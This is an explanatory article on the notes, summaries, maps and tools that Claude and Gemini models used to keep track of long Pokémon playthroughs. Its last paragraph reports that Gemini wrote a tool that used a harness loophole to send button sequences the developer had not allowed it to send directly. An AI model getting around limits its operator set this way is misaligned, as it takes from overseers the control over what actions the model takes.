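# Notes and knowledge bases that language models wrote during long Pokémon runs

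## The Pokémon runs and why the models needed notes

Since February 2025, large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, have played Pokémon video games on public live streams. The model looks at the game, reasons in writing about what to do and presses some buttons, and repeats this tens of thousands of times over days or months. The full history of a run is too long for any model to process at once, so the models relied on external notes, maps, summaries and lists of goals that they, or the software around them, saved and reloaded later.

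Pokémon Red and Blue, which Nintendo first released in 1996 for its Game Boy console, are two nearly identical role-playing games. The player steers a character through towns, forests and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them by fighting. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders. The mazes between the gyms have taken the models far more time than the fights. They include Mt. Moon, an early cave; the Team Rocket Hideout, where arrows on the floor send the player spinning across the room; Silph Co., an eleven-floor office building; and Victory Road, a cave where the player must push boulders onto switches. The game ends with five battles in a row, against the Elite Four and the Champion. Pokémon Crystal is a longer game from the next generation of the series, with sixteen badges, and FireRed is a remake of Red.

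Many items become useful only long after the player could first have picked them up. For example, the player needs a move called Strength to push the boulders in Victory Road. A warden teaches it in exchange for gold teeth, which lie on the ground in the Safari Zone, a park that the player visits much earlier and must cross in a limited number of steps. A child who walks past the teeth will probably remember them a week later, but a language model needs another way to keep track of them.

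### Who ran the streams, and why

David Hershey of Anthropic built Claude Plays Pokémon, the first of these streams. He helps the company's customers build agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, and began working with the game as a side project around June 2024. He told Engadget in *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* (2025) that he wanted to see how Claude performs when it "needs to work over a very long period of time". Programming a route through the game would have tested only whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it did well.

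Hershey told Abram Brown of The Information in February 2025 that Claude 3.0 Sonnet could not get the game going at all, and that 3.5 Sonnet gave him "glimmers of hope". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that week, got far enough that Anthropic opened a public stream on Twitch, though Hershey did not expect it to finish the game. Isabelle Bousquette of the Wall Street Journal reported in a January 2026 article carried by Mint that he has since tried the game with new models as they come out and shares what he learns with customers.

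Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon in response, but with a different aim. He wrote on the project's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), that Claude's setup had many shortcomings and that he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. A third independent developer, Jonathan Verron, built a stream for OpenAI's GPT models. According to Mint, Google and OpenAI later gave Zhang and Verron some support.

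Hershey tried to help his model as little as he could, while Zhang tried to give his model what it lacked. The runs are hard to compare mostly because of this difference, which was built into the software called the harness.

### The harness, the context window and the context reset

A harness is the program that shows the model the game, carries out its inputs and manages its stored records. Zhang's first harness ran in a loop. It took a screenshot, laid a grid over it, and read data from the emulator (the program that imitates the Game Boy), such as the player's position and the state of the team. It sent all this to Gemini, turned the reply into a button press and waited for the game to update. Each cycle is a step, though some sources call it an action or a turn. Hershey's harness also read data from the game's memory, because Claude often misread the pixelated screen.

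Each step adds an image, some reasoning, an input and a result to the model's context window, the limited amount of text and images that a model can take into account at one time. The window's size is measured in tokens, fragments of text that average somewhat less than a word. Claude's window held 200,000 tokens in the early runs. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a technical write-up of such a system, points out that a playthrough's history far exceeds that.

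A long Pokémon run can produce far more tokens than a model's context window can hold. In July 2026 an independent developer partly repeated one of Anthropic's runs and published the logs with an article, *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). A typical step in that run added 1,071 tokens, which would fill a 200,000-token window in fewer than 190 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in one building, Silph Co., according to Julian Bradshaw's *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), a history of the later Claude runs that a friend of Bradshaw's largely wrote. At the same rate, those steps would fill the window more than 250 times. Harnesses differ in how much each step adds, but even if this estimate is ten times too high, the steps in Silph Co. would not fit in the window.

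A bigger context window would solve only part of this problem. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind report which found that Gemini played worse once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. Gemini was very good at retrieving single facts from long texts, but less good at using a long history to choose its next move. Long histories also cost money because the model has to process them again at every step, and Zhang said he cut them short to save tokens.

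The harness clears the history from time to time and replaces it with a summary, which is called a context reset. Zhang's harness did this about every 100 steps, and the July 2026 replication did it every 20. In the replication, the harness prompted the model to write down where it was, what had worked, what had not and what it planned to do next, then deleted the rest of the history, including images. It kept a separate page of notes unchanged through each reset. Claude's harness on the stream also had a lasting store of notes, which Claude edited with a tool, while Gemini's first harness relied on summaries, goals and a map that filled in automatically.

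Playing does not change the model, because its training ended before the run began. After a reset, it has only that training, the current screen and whatever the harness loads back in. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a December 2025 post earlier in Bradshaw's series, compares the model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and writes constant notes to keep track of life. The comparison is a good one, provided one remembers that such a patient still knows a lot from before. The models' training had given them the names of the gym leaders, the outline of the plot and the rough location of many items, because the internet is full of Pokémon guides. But they had no lasting memory of their own run, such as which doors they had tried, which floor they had already searched or what they had left on the ground.

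Opus 4.5 explored the Safari Zone and took one item it needed, but left behind the gold teeth, which it had mentioned earlier. It then spent 112,000 steps in the Cinnabar Mansion, a three-floor maze of switches and barriers. By the time it needed the teeth to get Strength, there had been hundreds of resets since its visit to the Safari Zone. It went back and reached the spot quickly because the directions were in its notes.

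### The main runs

| When | Model | Game | Steps or hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | about 35,000 steps | three badges, not finished |
| To May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | 106,505 steps, 813 hours | finished, with some help from the developer |
| From 22 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | 36,801 steps, 406.5 hours | finished without help |
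| 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 steps | finished |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | finished |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | about 24,178 steps | finished, all sixteen badges |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | about 230,000 steps | eight badges, stuck in Victory Road |
| From early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | about 30,000 steps to Victory Road | stuck there for months |
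| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | about 112,000 steps (doubtful) | finished, the first Claude model to do so |
| June 2026 (announced) | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | about 50 hours | finished from screenshots alone |

Step counts are hard to compare between runs. A step may be a single button press in one project and a long sequence in another, and the rules also changed within projects. Opus 4.7 could queue more presses per step than earlier Claude models, so its step count understates its button presses relative to theirs.

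Claude's progress on Red was slow for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had three badges after roughly 35,000 steps in one run, and a public attempt went past 200,000 steps without earning more badges than that. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, the next models, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, reached the same sticking points faster but got no further.

Gemini had finished Blue in the meantime. Zhang was still developing his harness during that first run, and he sometimes intervened to improve Gemini's general decision-making. He said he gave only one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. For the second run, he wiped Gemini's records and promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left it permanently stuck. He restarted that run on 22 May 2025 so that viewers could watch it alongside the newly relaunched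 Claude stream.

Late that year, Zhang raced two Gemini models through Pokémon Crystal, as he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Gemini 3 Pro won all sixteen badges and beat Red, the hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*. Gemini 3 Pro took 24,178 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro also finished, after about 42,000, according to a less detailed report, Aigazine's *Gemini 3 Pro Beats Pokémon Crystal in 24,178 Turns*. Both accounts can be right only if Gemini 2.5 Pro kept playing after it lost the race, or if the 42,000-step figure comes from a different run.

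Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to get past the old obstacles. It collected all eight badges, then stalled in Victory Road because it could not see the switches. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about an eighth of the steps and also stalled there. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it beat the Champion in May 2026. Bradshaw's history and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) agree on the model and the month, and the Wall Street Journal had reported in January that no Claude model had finished the game. Its reported total of about 112,000 steps, which comes from Planned Obsolescence, is less certain. Bradshaw's history gives the same number for Opus 4.5's time in the Cinnabar Mansion, so someone may have confused the two.

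FireRed followed a month later. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of its new models, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had completed the game using only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Planned Obsolescence puts the playing time at about 50 hours, perhaps close to what a ten-year-old would need. Anthropic did not explain how the model kept track of its progress. The July replication assumes that it used periodic summaries and notes, which is reasonable because a complete run is too long for any context window.

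Anthropic showed the FireRed run as a time-lapse video on its launch page. Bradshaw's post treats Opus 4.7's win as the end of the cycle of Claude playing Red. It is unclear whether any of the three streams was still broadcasting in late 2026.

### What kind of evidence the runs left

The streams are the primary record. Viewers could read the models' reasoning as it appeared, and some kept tallies of steps and milestones. But months of video are hard to search, so most of the known details come from people who watched a great deal of it and wrote about what struck them. Their write-ups are candid and detailed, but they favour memorable failures over uneventful weeks, and the writers did not see everything. Bradshaw, who wrote a history of the runs, acknowledges not having followed the Opus 4.6 run closely.

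The developers' own notes, such as Zhang's information page and a partial list of changes to Claude's harness, are better sources on how the harnesses worked. There are few formal papers. Google included a breakdown of Gemini's play in a technical report, and Zhang co-wrote *Continual harness* (2026) with Seth Karten and others. *Harness-Zero* (2026), a later paper on harness design, cites *Continual harness*. The only source for the FireRed run is Anthropic's announcement, which gives no step count, cost or code.

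Almost every result in the table comes from a single run. A full playthrough takes too long and costs too much to repeat many times, and nobody has run all the models through the whole game on one harness. Zhang asked his viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark.

The models also knew about the games from training, so a correct line in their notes may record something they had read there or something they found out by playing. In the July 2026 replication, the developer told Fable 5 to ignore what it remembered about Pokémon and trust only the screen and its own notes. At step 78, Fable 5 wrote in those notes that its rival would choose Charmander and challenge it, before this had happened. It also wrote down an errand to deliver a parcel, including the city to visit and the person to speak to, 141 steps before it received the parcel.

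## How Claude's knowledge base was written and reloaded

The Claude API keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that a harness must therefore resend the instructions, tool descriptions and past actions with every call. The harness resent Claude's Pokémon notes in the same way, and a note could affect Claude's play only if it was in the prompt when Claude chose its next move.

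### The loop

When the stream opened in February 2025, the harness began each step by assembling a prompt. The prompt started with the tool definitions and the system prompt, a set of instructions that stayed the same throughout the game. These were followed by the knowledge base, the latest summary, and the history of recent tool calls and their results. The system prompt does not seem to have appeared on the stream. Anthropic described it as mostly tips on using the tools, with a few reminders, such as to use the knowledge base and not to trust what Claude already believed about Pokémon.

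Hershey described this design in a Latent Space podcast interview, *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon*. Summify's machine-written summary of the interview, *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, puts the system prompt at about 1,000 tokens, the whole prompt at up to about 100,000, and the knowledge base at no more than 8,000, or very roughly 6,000 words. The notes therefore took up less than a tenth of a full prompt, and most of the rest was history, including screenshots.

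Claude read all this, reasoned in writing and called one of three tools. The first changed the knowledge base. The second pressed a list of buttons that Claude supplied, such as up, up, right, A, with optional pauses, and returned a new screenshot. The third, called the navigator, took the coordinates of a spot on the current screen, worked out the shortest walkable route and pressed the buttons to get there. If there was no route, it returned an error message with the reason. Hershey added the navigator because Claude could have trouble even walking around a corner.

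The harness then added the call and its result to the history, checked the history's length, saved the game state and the notes, and started again. None of these steps added anything to the knowledge base automatically. If Claude found a ladder and did not call the first tool, the record of the ladder stayed in the history for a while and was then lost unless Claude mentioned it in a summary.

The position of the notes in the prompt affects the cost of each step. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed if everything before that text is unchanged, so its guide recommends putting stable text first. If the knowledge base comes before the history, the harness pays full price for the history again after each edit. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a harness that puts the notes at the very end of the prompt, beside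 the newest screenshot. A one-line mistake in that project, which left the tool definitions out of one type of call, had already shown how much the order matters by adding about a quarter to the cost of a run.

### Summary and reset

According to Summify, the harness limited the history to 30 messages. When the history passed that limit, the harness prompted Claude to write a detailed summary of its recent progress, including discoveries, battles, team changes and current objectives. The summary then replaced the history, as if it were Claude's first message. The knowledge base stayed the same, but a second model, the critic, then reviewed it and sent Claude comments.

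Thirty messages cover little play, only 15 steps if a tool call and its result count as two messages. At that limit, the roughly 35,000 steps of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's three-badge run included between about 1,200 and 2,300 resets, one every few minutes. A fact that Claude kept only in its summary was lost unless Claude carried it into every new summary. A fact in the knowledge base stayed until Claude changed it, so the knowledge base was the only safe place for anything Claude would need an hour later.

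Anthropic calls this kind of summarising compaction. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an Anthropic engineering post from September 2025, warns that a summary which cuts too much can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. A summary of a visit to the Safari Zone, for example, could easily leave out the gold teeth. The post recommends starting with a summary prompt that captures everything relevant, then trimming from there.

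Some models are much better at compaction than others. Anthropic tested it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. The newer models are probably better at searching too, so better summaries may not explain the whole gap. But Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that a larger compaction budget does little for a model that chooses badly what to keep.

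### What the overlay made unnecessary

The early knowledge base was a dictionary in the programmer's sense, a set of labelled sections that each hold some text. Its four sections were current status, game progress, current objectives and inventory. To change one, Claude named an operation (add, edit or delete), the section and the new text. The harness made the change and returned a confirmation, which meant only that it had stored the text, not that the text was true.

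Claude could already see much of what belonged in those four sections. Each time it pressed buttons or used the navigator, it received a new screenshot with an overlay of data read from the game's memory. The overlay showed the name of the current area, the player's exact coordinates, money and badges, and every item in the bag with its quantity. It listed each Pokémon's level, moves, remaining uses of each move, and hit points (HP), which measure how much more damage the Pokémon can take. It also marked which tiles on the current screen the player could walk on.

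Claude therefore didn't need to write down its badges, money or team's health, and the whole inventory section duplicated data that the harness already supplied. These copies could also mislead Claude, because a Pokémon's HP changes in the next fight but the figure in the notes stays the same until Claude edits it.

However, the overlay covered only the current screen. It didn't record where a ladder led, which trainers Claude had already beaten, what a character had said three towns earlier, or why Claude was walking north. Claude had to keep all of that in its notes.

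### A note from Cerulean City

One entry from the early stream mixes these kinds of information. Claude wrote it in the current status section shortly after reaching Cerulean City, the town beyond Mt. Moon. It had three injured Pokémon and was looking for a Pokémon Center, where the player heals the team for free. The table paraphrases and sorts the entry's main lines.

| What Claude wrote | Kind | Basis |
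|---|---|---|
| The player is in Cerulean City at (21, 26) with $1,839; Pikachu has 10 of 36 HP, Nidorino 10 of 51, Wartortle 28 of 51 | observation | the overlay |
| The team came through Mt. Moon and Route 4 | observation | recent play |
| TM04, an item that teaches a move, was on Route 4 at (57, 3) | observation | recent play |
| The Poké Mart, a shop, is at (24–26, 24–26) and has a red roof and a "MART" sign | inference | the screenshot |
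| The Bike Shop is at (13, 25); Claude first took it for the Pokémon Center | inference | the screenshot and a failed guess |
| The southwest and centre of the city are mapped | inference | Claude's view of its own progress |
| The Pokémon Center is at (18–23, 24–26), has a blue roof, and the player is at its entrance | error | the screenshot |
| Enter the Center and heal; then look for Misty's Gym, Nugget Bridge and Team Rocket; then consider using a Moon Stone | plan | the lines above, a character's remark and probably training |

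The building was an ordinary house. Claude recorded the mistake three times in the entry, as its current activity, in its list of landmarks and under navigation progress, and the first item of its plan depended on it. Claude did not mark these lines as less certain than the rest. They have coordinates, like the true ones, but the coordinates do not quite fit, because the player's own position falls inside the rectangle Claude gave for the building. Perhaps Claude counted the strip of ground in front of the door as part of the building.

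The roof colours don't help either. Bradshaw's *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* reports that the models play versions of the game that fans have modified to add colour, and that the roofs in Cerulean City are blue. It adds that every model confuses the Center and the Mart there at first, because later games in the series give one a red roof and the other a blue one. If the early stream used the same colours, Claude was also wrong that the Mart had a red roof.

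Some of the true lines were not much use. Claude wrote that it had identified paths between the major buildings and the obstacles that blocked direct routes, but it did not write down any of them. After the next reset, it could learn from that line only that it had once known the way. The line about TM04 was also of little use, because Claude had already picked the item up. The Bike Shop line was far more useful because it gave an exact position and ruled out a building that Claude had once mistaken for the Center.

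The line about Team Rocket, the game's criminal gang, may have been the most valuable in the plan. Claude had heard about the gang's activity from a character in the Pokémon Center on Route 4, and no overlay could have supplied that information. Claude probably knew about the gym and the bridge from training, since it had not found either yet.

This error did little harm. A few steps later, Claude tried to enter the building, nothing happened, and it worked out that it had the wrong one.

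### From one dictionary to many files

By the second public run, still in early 2025, separate files had replaced the dictionary. Claude wrote as many as it liked and loaded or unloaded them as needed. It typically had files for its overall strategy, progress, goals and the area it was exploring. When it entered a new town's Pokémon Center, it might open the file for that town and add the building's coordinates. After finishing Mt. Moon, it could unload the files for that area and load the ones for Cerulean City.

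Summify's *Claude Plays Pokémon Hackathon*, another machine-written summary, covers an event where Hershey spoke about the project. It contrasts updating a dictionary inside the prompt, as early versions did, with a file system from which an agent loads only what it needs. Files scale better because notes about distant places do not fill up the prompt. The disadvantage is that a note helps only if Claude decides to load it, whereas all 8,000 tokens of the dictionary were in view at every step. File and folder names matter more in such a system because Claude has to judge from them what to open. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better than earlier models at going back to its notes.

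In September 2025 Anthropic released a similar system, called the memory tool, to outside developers. It has commands for viewing, creating, deleting and renaming files, for replacing a piece of text, and for inserting text at a given line. The last two let a model correct one line without changing the rest of the file. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to keep the folder up to date, coherent and organised, and not to create new files unless necessary. Anthropic has not said whether the Pokémon stream uses this tool.

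Instructing Claude to tidy its notes risks losing useful ones. Engadget reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon because it wrongly believed it had crossed the cave. One viewer, commenting on Bradshaw's history, recalled that Opus 4.6 had written down what a boulder switch in Victory Road looked like, and that this helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note in a cleanup. That is one person's memory of a long stream, but if it is right, Claude deleted one of the most useful things it had learned in the run.

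While the store grew, Hershey removed other parts of the harness. According to Summify's account of the podcast interview, he dropped "band-aid" instructions when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out because the newer model did better with more freedom. He cut some tailored prompts for Opus 4.5. By the time of Opus 4.7, he had also removed the critic, hints for interpreting the picture, some general advice, and limits he had set on the memory files to prevent mistakes.

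*Agent Harness Design* explains the reasoning behind such cuts. Every part of a harness assumes that the model cannot do something, and that assumption may no longer hold for a better model. The guide's example is another agent, which Anthropic built for long tasks. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic added context resets. Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the agent no longer needed the resets. Pokémon runs still need them because the runs are so long.

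Hershey also kept adding help in some areas. Joshua Levine posted an excerpt from the project's list of changes for Opus 4.5, which shows that the navigator began to treat spin tiles and teleport tiles as obstacles. The harness also waited for the player to stop spinning before it took the next screenshot. Before these changes, a planned route could cross a spin tile and leave the player somewhere else, and Claude had no way to tell why. The changes reduced the work Claude had to do to detect and record such tiles.

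For Opus 4.7 he added a tool that zooms in on part of the screen and another that stores full or partial screenshots for later reference. The second let the model record something without first describing it in words. Opus 4.7 used it in Cerulean City while looking for the same building that the early note was wrong about. It mistook the Pokémon Center for the Mart because of its blue roof and walked past it. Then it found the real Mart, was briefly confused, and concluded from its stored screenshot that the building labelled "Poké" was probably the Center. According to Bradshaw's history, the tool helped slightly but did not determine the outcome of the run.

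### Notes that Anthropic published

Anthropic has cited Claude's Pokémon notes several times as evidence that its models are getting better at remembering. It first did so in May 2025, in *Claude 4*, the announcement of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. *Claude 4* states that Opus 4 far outperforms earlier models on memory when it has access to files, and shows a picture of a "Navigation Guide", captioned as real notes that Opus 4 took while playing. The announcement gives no step count or badge count with the picture. On the stream, Opus 4 got only as far as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, though it got there faster. The guide is good evidence that Opus 4 organised what it knew about getting around, but only weak evidence that this helped it much.

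The engineering post of September 2025 describes Claude keeping precise tallies over thousands of steps. In its example, Pikachu has gained 8 of a planned 10 levels after 1,234 steps of training. The consecutive digits in 1,234 suggest that Anthropic made up the example. The post adds that Claude mapped explored areas, kept track of its achievements and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents, all without any prompting about how to structure its memory. After a reset, Claude read these notes and continued training or exploration that took hours.

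The part about structure does not fit the early harness, which gave Claude four labelled sections to fill in. It is more plausible for the later files, but people can easily overlook how much a prompt influences the structure. The developer of the July 2026 replication first wrote that Fable 5 had invented all the headings in its notes, such as team, items and milestones. In a follow-up, *Further optimizing the vision-only harness*, the developer rechecked the code and found that the instructions had always asked for location, objective, team and lessons learned. The developer then changed the wording. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out the same mistake in the company's example without seeing the full prompt.

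Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares two models after about 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was still in the second town. It wrote down what characters told it, whether or not it mattered. Two of its files contained nearly the same information about the caterpillar Pokémon Caterpie and Weedle. In one of them, Claude used four lines to record that both are caterpillars, that only Weedle has poison, and that this is crucial for future encounters. The facts about the two Pokémon are correct, but one line would have been enough.

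Opus 4.6 had 10 files, sorted into folders, and three badges. One file held lessons from its own failures. Four of its lines appear in the guide, and they are quite different from each other:

- A fighting tip: knock out Bellsprout quickly with the move Bite, before it can put the team to sleep and trap it.
- A rule of the game: the bag holds at most 20 items, so throw away unneeded ones before entering a dungeon.
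- A generalisation about mazes of spin tiles: entering from a different row leads to a different place, so try every entry.
- A local fact: on floor B1F, the wall at row 16 is solid from column 9 to column 28, confirmed at step 14,557.

The overlay marked walkable tiles only on the current screen, so it could have supplied none of these except part of the last. By writing down the wall's full length, Claude could avoid testing it again after every reset. Even this line is ambiguous, though, because it gives a floor but no building, and several places in the game, including Mt. Moon, have a floor called B1F.

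The two models' files differ sharply, but Anthropic picked them and does not state whether both models played with the same harness and prompt. Sonnet 3.5 came out before the stream began, when Hershey's harness was at an early stage. Its files may come from a later rerun or from an older setup. If they come from an older setup, some of the difference would be due to the harness.

Anthropic published no notes from Fable 5's FireRed run. It claimed more generally in the launch announcement that the model improves its work by using its own notes, but its evidence comes from Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game divided into acts. Anthropic reports that access to lasting files improved Fable 5's performance there three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, and that Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. The size of either gain is hard to judge without the underlying scores.

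The replication is the closest available look at Fable 5's notes in FireRed, although its harness is a guess at Anthropic's. Fable 5 had to rewrite its whole page of notes to change anything. This kept the page short, because with each update the model had to decide what was still worth keeping. Early on, Fable 5 bumped into a ledge, found a gap in it, and noted that the player can cross ledges only downward. That line stayed in the notes through dozens of resets, and the model never struggled with a ledge again. This harness had no overlay, so Fable 5 also had to keep track of facts that the overlay had supplied to earlier Claude models. Its last page of notes listed its three Pokémon with their levels, the items in its bag and roughly how much money it had.

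## Gemini's summaries, maps, notepad and self-written tools

Claude had a lasting record of a place only if it chose to write one. In Zhang's Pokémon Blue runs, the harness mapped each place automatically as Gemini explored it, and Gemini wrote only summaries and goals. In later runs, Gemini also had a notepad and could write its own tools.

### What Gemini wrote during the Blue runs

In the system prompt, Zhang set the goal of beating the game, explained how the text represented the screen and gave a few general tips. Besides this prompt, Gemini received only the screenshot and a record of the run. The harness copied part of this record from the game, and Gemini models wrote the rest.

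| Record | Who wrote it | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Position, team and on-screen text | the harness, from the game's memory | every step |
| Map of explored tiles | the harness, from the game's memory | as Gemini explored |
| Summaries of recent play | Gemini | about every 100 steps, with a further compression every 1,000 |
| Goals | Gemini | during play |
| Criticism and advice | the critic, a second Gemini instance | every 25 steps |
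| Routes and boulder solutions | other Gemini instances | when Gemini called them |

Each summary stayed in the context window with the earlier ones until the harness compressed them all into a shorter text. At the rates in the table, the first run produced more than 1,000 summaries and about 106 compressions, and the second run produced about 368 summaries and 36 compressions.

Each summary covered roughly an hour of play, so Gemini had some detail about the past few hours, but anything much older had been condensed at least once more. If each compression also included the result of the previous one, a fact from the first day of the second run had to be kept through more than 30 compressions to remain at the end. In the Blue runs, Gemini had no free-text store like Claude's knowledge base. Zhang was still considering one in June 2025, when the roadmap in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* listed, with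 a question mark, letting Gemini write notes about important things.

The list of goals served part of the same purpose. Gemini kept a primary, secondary and tertiary goal, along with entries for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. Many tasks in the game need such a list because they have several stages in different places. For example, to cut down the small trees that block some paths, the player must find the move Cut, find a Pokémon that can learn it, add that Pokémon to the team and teach it the move. In the first run, Gemini got Cut by completing a quest aboard the S.S. Anne. It then worked out which Pokémon could learn the move, caught a Bellsprout, named it CHOPPY and taught it Cut.

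Gemini could also stick to a goal for a long time. In one run it lost to Misty, the Water-type gym leader. It then spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, which gained about 25 levels between them, and won the rematch. At the average pace of the two Blue runs, 24 hours is about 2,200 to 3,100 steps, so Gemini kept to this goal through 20 to 30 summaries, and it could keep to a mistaken goal for just as long.

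The critic, which Zhang called Guidance Gemini, looked at the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next. Zhang called these suggestions a walkthrough, but they came from the model's training, not a published guide. He warned that they were often wrong or incomplete.

### A map copied from the game

The map started out empty and showed only what Gemini had explored. For each explored tile, the harness stored the coordinates, the number of times Gemini had visited, and the type, such as ground, water, grass, a tree that the player can cut down, or a spin tile. It also marked exits to other maps. The harness put all of this into the prompt as XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. Viewers saw the map as a picture above the game, but Gemini received only the text version.

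Claude's mistaken note about the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City began with a misread screenshot. Gemini was no better at reading the screen. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* quotes Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to use the Game Boy's raw pixels, even though it had excellent scores on tests with real-world images. But the game stores the type of every tile in memory to check where the player can walk. The harness copied this data, so Gemini didn't have to identify the tiles from the screen. According to the same article, Gemini did not need to see the screen once it had the harness's text and tools.

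The map was also more complete than notes would have been, because the harness recorded the corridors Gemini walked down without Gemini having to judge which would matter later.

*Research Notes*, a developer's report on a different harness, shows what can go wrong when models label the map themselves. The developer ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red and gave them a tool for attaching permanent labels to map coordinates. A model could record which two places a door connects, for example, and the harness would show that label in text and on the screenshot. This works only if the model knows which tile it is looking at. Claude had been very bad at using its navigation tool because it could not tell the tiles apart, so the developer had to print grid coordinates on the screenshot. Without them, Claude could easily have attached a correct label to the wrong tile permanently.

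Some viewers thought Zhang's map was cheating. He disagreed, because people build mental maps as they play and language models could not yet do that on their own. *is gemini now better than claude at pokemon*, an analysis from the time of the first Blue run, treats the text map and Gemini's more detailed text labels as significant differences from Claude's harness.

A lasting map is especially useful in the Safari Zone, where the player pays for each visit and must leave after walking 500 tiles. Gemini had to cross four areas there to collect what it needed for the moves Surf and Strength. This took 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second. The map kept every tile from the failed visits, so Gemini could plan each new attempt knowing more of the park.

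### What the map left to the model

Unlike Claude's harness, Zhang's had no automatic navigator, so Gemini either planned a route itself or called the pathfinder, another instance of Gemini with a specialised prompt. The pathfinder simulated a route-finding method in its written reasoning, without running a program, then checked the result against the map.

One such method is breadth-first search. It starts from the player's tile and marks every tile one move away, then every tile two moves away, and so on until it reaches the destination. Following the marks back gives a shortest route. A program does this quickly and without mistakes, but a language model doing it in prose has to keep track of hundreds of tiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro could often manage it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, often failed to find simpler paths with the same harness, so an accurate map was not enough for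 a weaker model.

Even 2.5 Pro had trouble when the destination looked close but could be reached only by a long detour. On floor B3F of the Rocket Hideout, an item and the correct staircase both lie to the south, but the direct way is blocked. On the third floor of Victory Road, the player must similarly ignore the ladders and exits to the south and push a boulder from the upper right all the way to a switch in the upper left. The pathfinder solved the B3F maze on the first attempt when it received the whole problem at once, but Gemini did worse when it worked towards the stairs a few steps at a time.

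The map was included in Gemini's prompt automatically, but Gemini had to call the pathfinder itself. When its Pokémon were badly hurt, its reasoning filled up with repeated reminders to heal or escape, and it sometimes went for long stretches without calling the tool.

Zhang's system prompt told Gemini to explore, and blank areas on the map gave it places to go. This stopped working in places it had already explored. After Gemini finished Blue for the first time, the stream kept running and it got lost in Mt. Moon. One viewer suspected that the completed map was making things worse, because no unexplored area was left to draw Gemini in the right direction. Gemini could have noticed from the visit counter that it was walking in circles, but only if it took the numbers into account.

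The harness could also leave out important information. In the eighth gym of Pokémon Crystal, the player has to push boulders through holes, but the data the harness read from the game's memory did not show which boulders had fallen. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Gemini 3 Pro was stuck in a loop there until it noticed the fallen boulders in the screenshot. Data copied from a game's memory is reliable, but a model that relies only on that data will miss anything the developer didn't think to copy.

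### From hand-written agents to general tools

In the Blue runs, Zhang supplied two specialist agents, the pathfinder and one for boulder puzzles. Each was a saved prompt that the harness gave to a fresh instance of the model along with a particular problem. Zhang added the boulder agent late in the first run, after Gemini had solved two of Victory Road's four puzzles on its own and was making slow progress on the other two. Its prompt explained how boulders move and what form the answer should take. Gemini then solved some of the difficult puzzles on the first attempt.

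Gemini 2.5 Pro had written most of the text of both prompts, but Zhang had noticed that Gemini was struggling, decided that an agent would help, and added one. In the next runs, he left those decisions to the model.

According to *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Zhang replaced the hand-written specialists with general tools, starting with Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow. Gemini beat the game on hard mode in August 2025. The tools let Gemini define an agent by writing a prompt, write and run code, save code as a reusable tool, and edit a free-text notepad that stayed available throughout the run. Gemini used them to build pathfinders, battle advisers and scripts that nobody had specifically asked for.

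The notes and the Blue pathfinder were both prone to error because a model had to reinterpret written instructions each time it read them. A correct search program removes that source of error and returns the same correct route on every call, as long as the map is accurate and Gemini calls the program properly.

In Crystal, Gemini wrote a tool that got around a limit in the harness. Zhang did not allow Gemini to send complicated sequences of button presses directly, which made tasks such as renaming a Pokémon awkward. But a custom tool could have a setting that made the harness press whatever buttons the tool returned. Gemini used this setting in press_sequence, a general tool for sending a series of presses at once. Karten and colleagues call the setting a loophole.

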